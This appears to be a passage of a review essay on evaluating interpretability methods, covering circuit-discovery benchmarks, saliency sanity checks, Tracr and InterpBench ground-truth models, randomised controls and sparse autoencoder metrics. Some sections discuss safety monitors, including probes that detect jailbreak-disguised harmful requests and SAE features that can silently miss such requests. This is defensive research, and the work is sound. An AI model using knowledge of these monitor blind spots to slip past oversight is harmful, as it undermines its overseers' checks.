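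Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this work the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit discovery mostly on the standard tasks. Their library, CircuitKIT, generates pairs from a user's own data, so they have some reason to emphasise the problem. But their own testing fits the pattern, since they have validated seven of the library's 13 discovery algorithms only on IOI in GPT-2. If they are right about the bottleneck, researchers should use a wider range of tasks as tools like theirs spread.

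The choice of model also limits the choice of task. Researchers know GPT-2 Small well and can run it with little compute, but there isn't much point in looking for the mechanism of something a model can't do. Mueller and colleagues measured its accuracy at 0.92 on IOI, 0.06 on the colour questions, 0.03 on ARC and 0.00 on addition. Guessing among the four options would give 0.25 on the colour questions, so the model must often fail to name an option at all. Choosing GPT-2 Small therefore rules out most tasks that people would want a model to perform.

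A task can also be unsuitable because the model always gets it right. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wanted to predict failures, so they needed a task that the model sometimes gets wrong, with prompts they could vary in a controlled way. IOI met both conditions.

### Fruit flies and other species

Wang and colleagues defend their narrow focus by comparing it to biologists' use of a few model organisms, such as fruit flies, to learn about many species. Later work on IOI supports them in one respect. Miller and colleagues could show how much the patching procedure matters because they had a well-described circuit and a published figure of 87% to compare with. Others used the same circuit to show that ACDC misses negative heads and that overlap with a reference circuit is weak evidence of faithfulness. If each team had studied its own task, nobody could have told whether a disagreement between two papers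 came from the task, the model or the method.

This defence is strongest while people are still finding errors, and weakens as researchers grow too familiar with the example. In an answer reproduced by Haklay and colleagues, GPT-5 described the main groups of heads in the IOI circuit, although it credited the work to Anthropic rather than Redwood Research, where the lead researchers worked. Because the model may be recalling the circuit, as Claude did, its agreement with the published answer proves little. Biologists also test findings from flies on other animals before relying on them in medicine, and circuit researchers have done less of this kind of testing.

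The available evidence suggests that methods carry over better than particular circuits. In a first look at GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of them did not attend to the two names as the name movers in GPT-2 Small do. For the second track of MIB, Mueller and colleagues tested IOI only in GPT-2 Small, using heads from the original study, and left later entrants to find the corresponding heads in other models. Attribution patching, by contrast, does far better than random choice on every task in the Llama-3.1 table, including tasks its developers never used.

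*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) directly tested transfer between tasks. Khadka trained a program to delete connections using four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion, then applied it without further training to seven other behaviours, such as choosing the right pronoun or completing an acronym. On the pronoun task, the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.997 and included all seven components that earlier researchers had identified. On a simple logic puzzle, the program kept 1,175 connections and faithfulness was 0.826. After a little extra training on the puzzle, it kept only 290 connections and faithfulness rose to 0.920.

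A program can learn something from the three standard tasks that is useful elsewhere, although searching separately for each behaviour still gives smaller circuits with less compute. But the program did not do the whole search, because attribution patching with integrated gradients had already narrowed about 32,000 connections to the 3,000 most promising for each new behaviour. All seven behaviours have short answers that are easy to score, and the experiments used only GPT-2 Small. The experiments did not test whether the program would work on a larger model or on behaviour like flattery, where even the prompts are hard to write.

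## Can models with known mechanisms show which interpretability methods work?

Geng and colleagues showed that the published docstring circuit is a poor standard for judging interpretability methods, but they had no correct circuit to replace it. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a network whose mechanism they know in advance. People who explain image classifiers had already learned how easily a method can mislead its users when they have no known correct answer to check it against.

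### Explanations that survive a ruined network

A saliency map is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, ∂S/∂x, where S is the classifier's score for a category and x is the image. The gradient shows how much the score would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Researchers had proposed many refinements by 2018, often because the maps looked better.

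In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the map after each layer. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. A map that stays the same in either test cannot explain what the original network learned about the images.

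Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed, but the maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a neural network.

Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values. For a linear classifier w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, this gives the map (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). If the second pixel is black, x₂ is 0, so its value on the map is 0 whatever the weights are. The outline of a white digit on a black background therefore remains visible in the map even if the network has learned nothing. When Adebayo and colleagues tested such methods, randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the values, but a person could still make out the object.

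*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. Some of its experiments used images that each contained a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. The correct map is partly known in this case, because it should highlight the object that determines the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test. The earlier failure is still a good reason not to trust a map just because it looks right, but it is a weaker reason to reject guided backpropagation for every task.

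### Removing the important pixels

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher ranks pixels by their supposed importance, removes the top-ranked ones from the images and trains a new network on what remains. If accuracy falls sharply, the ranking probably found useful pixels. Without retraining, accuracy might fall only because the old network had never seen images with missing pixels.

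Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose a classifier recognises pandas by the left ear, but the right ear would do just as well. A correct map highlights the left ear. After the researcher removes that ear from the images, the retrained network learns to use the right ear and its accuracy stays the same, so the correct map gets a bad score. The paper that introduced ROAR acknowledges that accuracy might not fall until all the redundant information is gone.

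When *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, three well-known methods did very badly. Accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels they ranked highest had been removed. The paper's own method did much better, but slightly worse than two rivals with smoother maps. Smoothing its maps as well closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR, which many researchers had used to compare methods. Blurring the maps could therefore raise a method's score without revealing anything more about the network.

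### Turning a program into a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) starts with a known mechanism and builds a model that uses it. Its compiler takes a short, human-readable program and calculates the weights of a transformer that carries it out, without any training.

The programs are in a language called RASP, whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. A select operation chooses which positions to read from, and an aggregate operation averages the values there. Together they do the work of an attention head. This program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

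```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input x, a, c, x it works as follows.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the operations and their inputs.
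2. It works out which values each variable can take.
3. It translates each operation into a feed-forward block or an attention block.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that each one comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, the shared memory that all the layers read from and write to, and stacks the blocks.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

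The network for this program has a residual stream with 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds the answer. The first attention layer does nothing and is there only because transformers start with one. The first feed-forward layer writes is_x, and the second attention layer averages the is_x values of every position so far, with equal weight. The last feed-forward layer also does nothing.

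A discovery method should recover exactly this mechanism. If we treat each layer as one component, 15 connections are possible between the input, the four layers and the output, and only four matter. The first feed-forward layer takes the tokens from the input. The second attention layer takes the positions from the input and is_x from the feed-forward layer, and its result goes to the output. Patching can confirm the role of is_x. If a researcher changes its first value from 1 to 0, the outputs should become 0, 0, 0 and 1/4.

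Real networks are much less tidy and often seem to use superposition, storing more features than there are dimensions by letting the features overlap. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by training a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The program above still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. A network that sorts numbers also kept almost perfect accuracy when compressed, but it worked differently. The original used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, whereas the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single quantity, so the compiler's labels no longer described the mechanism exactly.

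### Training a network to follow a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to build networks with both realistic weights and a known circuit. They started with an ordinary network and assigned some of its attention heads and feed-forward layers to the steps of a program. They then trained it with interchange interventions, which apply activation patching during training.

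Let P be the program, N the network, b the main input, s the other input and y the correct answer for b. Write N(b; C ← s) for the network's output on b when component C has its value from s. The training reduces three losses:

- Matching: Loss( P(b; V ← s), N(b; C ← s) ), where C is the component assigned to step V.
- Strictness: Loss( y, N(b; U ← s) ), where U is a component outside the circuit.
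- Behaviour: Loss( y, N(b) ).

The matching loss comes from an earlier method. If b is x, a, c, x and s begins with another letter, patching is_x at the first position with its value from s should change the network's outputs in the same way as the program's. But with this loss alone, heads outside the circuit can still affect the outputs. Gupta and colleagues added the strictness loss, which penalises the network whenever patching a component outside the circuit changes the answer.

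InterpBench has 86 of these networks. In 85, the circuit comes from a RASP program for a simple task, such as removing repeated tokens, flagging spam by its keywords or checking whether a word has an odd number of letters. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from an existing collection. The remaining network follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

The researchers tested 16 of the program networks in detail, along with the IOI network. Patching a single component outside the circuit almost never changed the answer. The worst case was a component in the network that computes the fraction of x's, where patching changed the answer 9% of the time.

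Other kinds of patching gave less reassuring results. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, the researchers replaced components with zeros one at a time. Half of the components outside the circuit changed the answer at least 75% of the time. The researchers also replaced all the outside components at once with their average values. Two of the 16 networks still got everything right, but the network that computes the fraction of x's was never within 0.05 of the correct answer. It was within 0.25 on 84.1% of inputs, but that is a wide margin for a number between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues accept that the results with zeros may show that their circuits "are not entirely true", though they add that such replacements can disrupt any network. Even in these networks, which components count as part of the correct circuit depends partly on how researchers patch.

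### Scoring the connections a method finds

Suppose a network has 50 possible connections, or edges, and ten of them form the true circuit. A method proposes 12 connections, of which eight are right. Its precision is the share of its proposals that are correct, 8/12 or 67%. Its recall is the share of the true circuit that it found, 8/10 or 80%. Its false-positive rate is the share of the 40 other connections that it included, 4/40 or 10%.

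Most methods give each connection a score and keep those above a threshold. A lower threshold raises recall but usually lets in more false positives. The AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true connection scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

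In a large network, a method can have a good AUROC but poor precision. The published IOI circuit has 1,041 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 connections. A method with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% would correctly identify about 833 of these connections but also include nearly 3,100 wrong ones, giving it a precision of only 21%.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods by their AUROC on the 16 networks. Two were versions of subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components or connections to keep, with a penalty for each one kept. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen score from the other method, with ties counted as half.

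| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.00006 | 91.0% |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 74.2% |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.028 | 54.1% |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 55.5% |

Conmy and colleagues had found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing on a few hand-made circuits, so the larger set of answer keys helped to separate ACDC from the version of subnetwork probing that works on components. ACDC's advantage over subnetwork probing on connections is tiny, and slightly smaller than its advantage over integrated gradients. The paper still calls ACDC substantially better than the first method and indistinguishable from the second, because only the first comparison has a p-value below 0.05.

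### From known mechanisms to unknown ones

Lindner and colleagues describe a test on compiled models as a minimum bar, because a method that cannot find four connections in a tidy network is unlikely to find a thousand in a messy one. Suppose half of all new methods work on real models, and 95% of those pass the test, but so do 60% of the methods that don't work. A pass then raises the probability that a method works from 50% to only 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%.

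Passing a test on ground-truth models is weak evidence because these models lack much of what makes real models difficult. InterpBench's networks each perform one small task, so they have few features to store in superposition. They also have little redundancy. In the IOI network, patching a typical component of the circuit changes the answer 99% of the time. In GPT-2 Small, Gupta and colleagues found that patching a component of the published circuit changed the answer only 2.8% of the time on average, and that some components outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it. RASP also cannot express components that only make an answer more or less likely, so testing ACDC on compiled programs would not reveal its tendency to miss the negative name movers.

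A failure is strong evidence against a method only if the reason for the failure also applies to real models. Attribution patching did worst on InterpBench, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that the way they trained the 16 networks may be responsible. They trained each network until it passed every interchange test on held-out data, and found that this left very small gradients. Attribution patching relies on gradients. Croce and Hein had found a similar problem with attacks on image classifiers. On MIB, attribution patching was among the best methods for Llama-3.1, although MIB measured faithfulness instead of how well methods recovered known connections. If artificial training made 30% of good methods fail the easy test instead of 5%, a failure would lower the probability in the example to only 43%. Gupta and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that methods which fail on their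 networks will also fail on leading language models.

One of InterpBench's creators still finds it plausible that better ground-truth models could drive progress. Researchers could then concentrate on making the test networks realistic enough, rather than guarding against every way of fooling themselves. A sceptic replied that this cannot work as well as benchmarks do for capabilities, because researchers can't be sure which algorithm an ordinarily trained network has learned, and a network forced to use a known algorithm may be unrealistic. The sceptic nevertheless considered ground-truth models a very valuable line of research.

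Gupta and colleagues' own measurements illustrate the dilemma. They built networks in three ways and compared them with ordinarily trained networks. The table's second column shows how far the distribution of weights for the fraction program is from the ordinary one, with 0 meaning the two are identical. The third column shows how similarly the networks behave, over five programs, after researchers remove the parts ACDC rejects.

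| How the network was built | Difference in weights | Correlation in behaviour | Do outside components matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled with Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 | No, by design |
| Trained with the strictness loss | 0.16 | 0.80 | Very little under interchange |
| Trained without it | 0.12 | 0.86 | Often |

The most natural networks are those whose intended circuits are least reliable as ground truth, though Gupta and colleagues warn that the last two rows are too close to support a firm conclusion. The strict networks are a good compromise, since they are far more natural than compiled ones and their circuits are mostly right. Researchers could improve both naturalness and circuit reliability and report them separately, but a higher AUROC on such networks would not prove that a method works on a language model.

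A more direct check would compare how methods rank on models with known mechanisms and on models with unknown ones. The results so far are mixed. Attribution patching with integrated gradients did well on both InterpBench and MIB, but plain attribution patching did well only on MIB.

### What a dead salmon adds

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 places contain only noise and each has a 5% risk of a false alarm, about 500 will look significant.

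*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, because many of its methods, including probes, circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. According to the paper, the deeper cause is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same evidence. For example, if either of two pathways in a network is enough to produce an answer, two circuits that each contain only one of the pathways can both look faithful.

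They propose running each method on copies of the network with random weights as well. If B is the number of copies and m is the number on which the method scores at least as well as on the real network, the p-value is

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1).

They tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the same layer in 20 randomised copies. This can happen because even a random network produces different activations for "wonderful" and "terrible", and the probe can learn the difference. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, BERT's middle layers beat the random copies, so some probe results do pass the test.

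With 20 copies, however, the test is coarse. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, and it rises to 9.5% if just one copy matches the real model's score by chance. A researcher who tests all 12 of BERT's layers needs a stricter limit than 5% to avoid repeating the salmon mistake. That would take several hundred copies, which is easy for a small probe but requires a lot of computation for a slow method on a large model.

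Researchers can use a randomised control on the models people care about, but they have an answer key only for networks built with a known mechanism. Suppose a safety team trains a probe to predict which requests will lead a new model to give dangerous advice, and the probe is right 85% of the time. If a probe on a randomised copy of the model does equally well, the team's probe is probably just recognising alarming words. It may still be a useful filter, but it isn't evidence of what the model learned. If the probe on the real model does clearly better, training must have added something, though the team still wouldn't know whether the model uses it when answering. Méloux and colleagues call the random comparison "a very low bar". A ground-truth model is a harder test in this respect, because a method can beat every random copy and still pick the wrong four connections.

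## What did better sparse autoencoder scores show?

Researchers build sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the hope of finding the concepts inside a language model, but nobody has a list of the correct concepts to check the results against. In 2024, researchers mostly judged an SAE by how accurately it could reconstruct a model's activations with only a few features active at a time. New designs kept improving these scores, and several groups have since tested whether the SAEs also became more useful.

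### How an SAE rewrites activations

At each layer, a language model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that many SAE studies use, the list has 2,304 numbers. Single numbers rarely have a clear meaning, which researchers usually put down to superposition. An SAE tries to separate the overlapping concepts by rewriting the list x as a much longer list h, with one entry per feature. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give the standard formulas. The encoder computes

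h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E),

where training sets the weights W_E and the constants b_E, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. The decoder then tries to recover x:

x̂ = W_D h + b_D.

Each column of W_D is the direction that one feature contributes to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

which is the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the entries of h, so the SAE pays for every feature it activates, and λ sets the price.

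Suppose x has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reconstruct x perfectly from 3 × (1, 0) and 4 × (0, 1), or from 5 × (0.6, 0.8) alone. With λ at 0.1, the sparsity penalty is 0.7 for the two features and 0.5 for the single one, so training favours the single feature. Researchers hope that the directions that allow reconstruction from so few features are the concepts the model itself uses.

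### L0 and loss recovered

Researchers usually report two numbers for an SAE. L0 is the average number of features that are active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser description. Loss recovered is a measure of fidelity. To calculate it, they replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, let the model carry on from there, and see how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. If H_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, H* its loss with the reconstruction and H₀ its loss when zeros replace the activations, then

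loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀).

With losses of 2.0, 2.5 and 12.0, this is (2.5 − 12.0) / (2.0 − 12.0), or 95%.

That score sounds nearly perfect partly because the standard of comparison is low, since a model with zeros in place of its activations can hardly predict anything. If the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the model typically gives the correct next token only about 61% of the probability it gave before.

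An SAE can nearly always improve its reconstruction by using more features, so researchers compare designs by their sparsity-fidelity trade-off, which is the fidelity each one reaches at a given L0.

### Four designs in three months

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives a timeline of SAE designs that begins with the original ReLU version in October 2023. Four of the best-known successors came out within three months of each other.

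| Design | Date | How it decides which features are active |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | May 2024 | A separate part of the encoder switches features on or off, and another part sets their strength |
| TopK | June 2024 | It keeps the K strongest features for each token |
| JumpReLU | July 2024 | Each feature has its own learned threshold |
| BatchTopK | July 2024 | It keeps the strongest activations in a whole batch of tokens |

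The penalty makes all of the original SAE's features a little too weak, and the Gated design corrects this. In the example with (3, 4), an activation of 4.95 gives a slightly lower loss than the correct value of 5, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error. TopK drops the penalty and directly fixes the number of active features per token. BatchTopK fixes only the average number per token across a batch. If K is 50 and the batch has 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 50,000 strongest activations, so one token can have 80 active features and another 20.

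These fixes were sensible, and they worked by the usual standard. When Karvonen and colleagues compared the designs at an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best trade-off, followed by TopK, JumpReLU and Gated, with the original design last. They also write that papers on new designs typically made this trade-off their main result, while findings about interpretability were often secondary or inconclusive. In their view, many researchers defaulted to optimising the trade-off, despite its known faults, because the available tests were limited in scope.

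SAEBench's account of how researchers measured progress on SAEs is good evidence about habits in the field, since some of the people behind it had designed SAEs themselves, though they also had a new benchmark to recommend. It doesn't explain why researchers chose to work on SAEs at all.

### How the score can improve while the features get worse

Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1. It would only need a separate feature for each activation. In the small example, it would have one feature for (3, 4), another for (3, 5), and so on. This SAE would get the best possible score, but nobody would learn anything about the model from its features.

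Real SAEs have too few features to go that far, but they can still exploit the score in a milder way called feature absorption. Suppose a model represents "mammal" with a unit vector m and adds a perpendicular unit vector p if the mammal is a pig. The activation for a pig is then m + p. An SAE with a clean feature for each concept would activate both features at strength 1, giving an L0 of 2 and a penalty of 2λ.

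Training can lead to a solution with a lower penalty. The "pig" feature's direction becomes the combined direction of m and p, and the "mammal" feature stays off whenever the animal is a pig. Since a feature's direction has length 1, the "pig" feature now needs a strength of √2. The reconstruction is still perfect, but L0 falls to 1 and the penalty to 1.41λ. If 10 of 40 texts about mammals are about pigs, the "mammal" feature now misses a quarter of the mammal texts, even though the SAE has a better score than before.

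The gaps are often harder to guess than this one. SAEBench gives the example of a feature for words that begin with S, which fires on 95% of them and misses an arbitrary 5%. A safety team that used a feature to detect dangerous requests could miss some of them in a similar way without knowing it.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team described another weakness in March 2025. L0 is the sum of the features' firing rates, so it doesn't depend on how the firing is spread among them. A hundred features that each fire on 1% of tokens give an L0 of 1, and so do 99 features that each fire on 0.5% of tokens plus one that fires on 50.5%. People can rarely interpret a feature that fires on half of all tokens, but it survives training if it improves the reconstruction.

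The team changed the penalty for JumpReLU SAEs so that it penalized frequent features more heavily, which removed most of them. Interpretability stayed the same or improved slightly when the team gave more weight to features that fire often, but reconstruction at a given L0 became slightly worse. Anyone who compared the two versions only by their sparsity-fidelity trade-off would have rejected the change.

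### Eight measures instead of one

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs with seven designs and scored them on eight metrics.

| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well with the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few features are enough to recognise a known concept, such as positive sentiment |
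| Feature absorption | How often a general feature fails because a more specific one has taken its place |
| RAVEL | Whether changing features can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the features for one concept leaves classifiers for other concepts unharmed |
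| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous biological knowledge and leaves the rest |

The most interesting results came from the Matryoshka SAE, a December 2024 design named after Russian nesting dolls. During training, a small group of its features has to reconstruct the activations alone, as does a larger group that contains the small one, and so on. The small group has too few features to give every animal its own, so training pushes it to keep a general one for "mammal".

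Matryoshka SAEs had a slightly worse sparsity-fidelity trade-off than TopK and BatchTopK, but in the usual L0 range of 40 to 200 they were the best on five of the eight metrics. These included absorption and most tests of disentanglement, or how well an SAE separates concepts. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the dictionary size from about 4,000 features to 65,000, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved, but most designs other than Matryoshka scored worse on absorption and on removing spurious correlations.

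The advantage often disappeared at an L0 above 200. On spurious correlations, it did not appear in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, perhaps because that model represents professions and gender less clearly. Most of the new metrics also need labelled concepts, so they cover only a small fraction of an SAE's features. Still, they showed that ranking designs by the usual trade-off could put them in the wrong order for people who want separate concepts.

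SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another. Its creators acknowledge that on several of the tasks, methods without any SAE do better.

### Steering against a plain request

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods can steer a model, which means making it bring a chosen concept into its answers. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in the larger Gemma-2-9B. For example, a model steered towards the concept "Golden Gate Bridge" might be asked to recommend somewhere to visit, and its answer should include the bridge. A language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0.

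They also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a text. One of the simplest methods, difference in means, takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. It needed only 144 example texts per concept.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
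| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with the example texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

For detection, prompting means asking a language model whether the concept is present. The SAEs did badly even though the list of concepts came from the labels of their own features. A language model had written those labels, and many of them describe particular words better than ideas. Wu and colleagues accept that bad labels explain part of the result. The two SAE rows support this for detection, where choosing the feature with example texts raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917 (though counting words did almost as well), but steering didn't improve.

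In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal. When they chose and labelled features with a supervised procedure, their SAEs came close to LoRA's performance on AxBench, so the original test did underrate SAEs. But LoRA had scored well below prompting, and needing supervision removes some of the appeal of SAEs, which was that they find concepts without anyone specifying them in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering, although the field had worked hard to keep L0 low.

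### Probing in difficult conditions

Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing as a task on which SAEs should have an advantage. An ordinary probe learns from all of a model's activations and can pick up accidental patterns. A probe that uses only a few meaningful SAE features might pick up fewer of them, especially when there is little data or some of the labels are wrong.

The study collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods would improve a hypothetical researcher's results. For each dataset, the researcher picks the method that does best on validation data and then uses it on the test data. This is stricter than reporting the best of many SAEs on the test data, since one of them could score well there by chance.

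With plenty of balanced data, she picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and her average result got slightly worse. SAEs also gave no meaningful improvement when data was scarce or unbalanced. The researchers compared single probes directly in two other settings, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data, and ordinary logistic regression did better on average than the SAE probe in both.

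A feature can look right and still be too narrow. One that seemed to represent living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the sentences, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use every token in a text instead of only the last one. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 60 datasets, and the SAE probes won 19.6% of the time. When they gave the ordinary probes a good way to use every token too, the figure fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak baseline.

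The researchers also ran the most direct test of whether better scores had helped, by probing with eight sparse autoencoder designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

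### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues chose a task more clearly connected to safety. They trained probes to detect when a user wants harmful help, including when a jailbreak disguises the request, and tested the probes on new datasets and new jailbreaks. They expected a probe that used a few SAE features to generalise better to these.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999 even on the new prompts. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, and they did well on similar prompts but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap between single features and the linear probe.

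Another experiment suggests that some of the information was lost in the SAE's reconstruction. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the reconstruction instead of the original activations. This lowered the AUROC by only 0.002 on prompts like those in training, but by 0.048 on prompts unlike them, where a safety monitor most needs to work.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because the linear probe also benefited from a data correction that the SAE had helped the researchers make. While inspecting the SAE's features, they noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so they cleaned the data before training the final probes.

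Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority. They thought the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they did not call them useless. They advised others to spend much less effort on improving the sparsity-fidelity trade-off and more on understanding why SAEs fail.

### Good scores from random networks

All these tests measure whether an SAE is useful, but an SAE could describe the model faithfully without helping with steering or probing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual scores are evidence of faithfulness. They trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models and on copies with random weights, much as Adebayo and colleagues had randomised image classifiers to test saliency maps.

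In the larger models, a language model could describe the features from the random copies about as well as those from the trained model. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model random noise in place of each word, and the descriptions then did little better than chance. The description score therefore depends on the input, but much of what it measures may be structure in the text. A random network may preserve that structure well enough for an SAE to find it, just as probes could sort film reviews using randomised copies of BERT.

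Heap and colleagues then measured how many different tokens each feature responds to, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is token i's share of the feature's total activation. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random copies it did not. Trained models do therefore contain something that random ones lack, but the standard scores hardly registered it.

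In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made data with known features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. Some directions appeared often and most were rare, as seems to be the case in real models. They then trained SAEs with exactly the right number of features and the right L0.

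All four designs had similar reconstruction scores, explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. But TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Matryoshka's nested groups are meant for related concepts like "pig" and "mammal", whereas these features were independent of each other, which makes its poor result less surprising.

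Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping part of each SAE random. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.

| Measure | Partly random SAE | Normal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In one of the partly random versions, each feature's direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. Such an SAE could still learn a good deal about the model. For example, a direction made of 0.8 times the starting point and 0.6 times an unrelated concept's direction is within the limit. Its similarity to that concept is 0.6, while two unrelated directions in Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. In the stricter versions,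 either the directions or the patterns that activate the features stayed completely random, but the other half of the SAE could still learn. Korznikov and colleagues report that these versions remained competitive too. Their results are strong evidence that the scores can't be used to verify an SAE's features, but weaker evidence that normal SAEs learn nothing real.

### What the DeepMind team would have done differently

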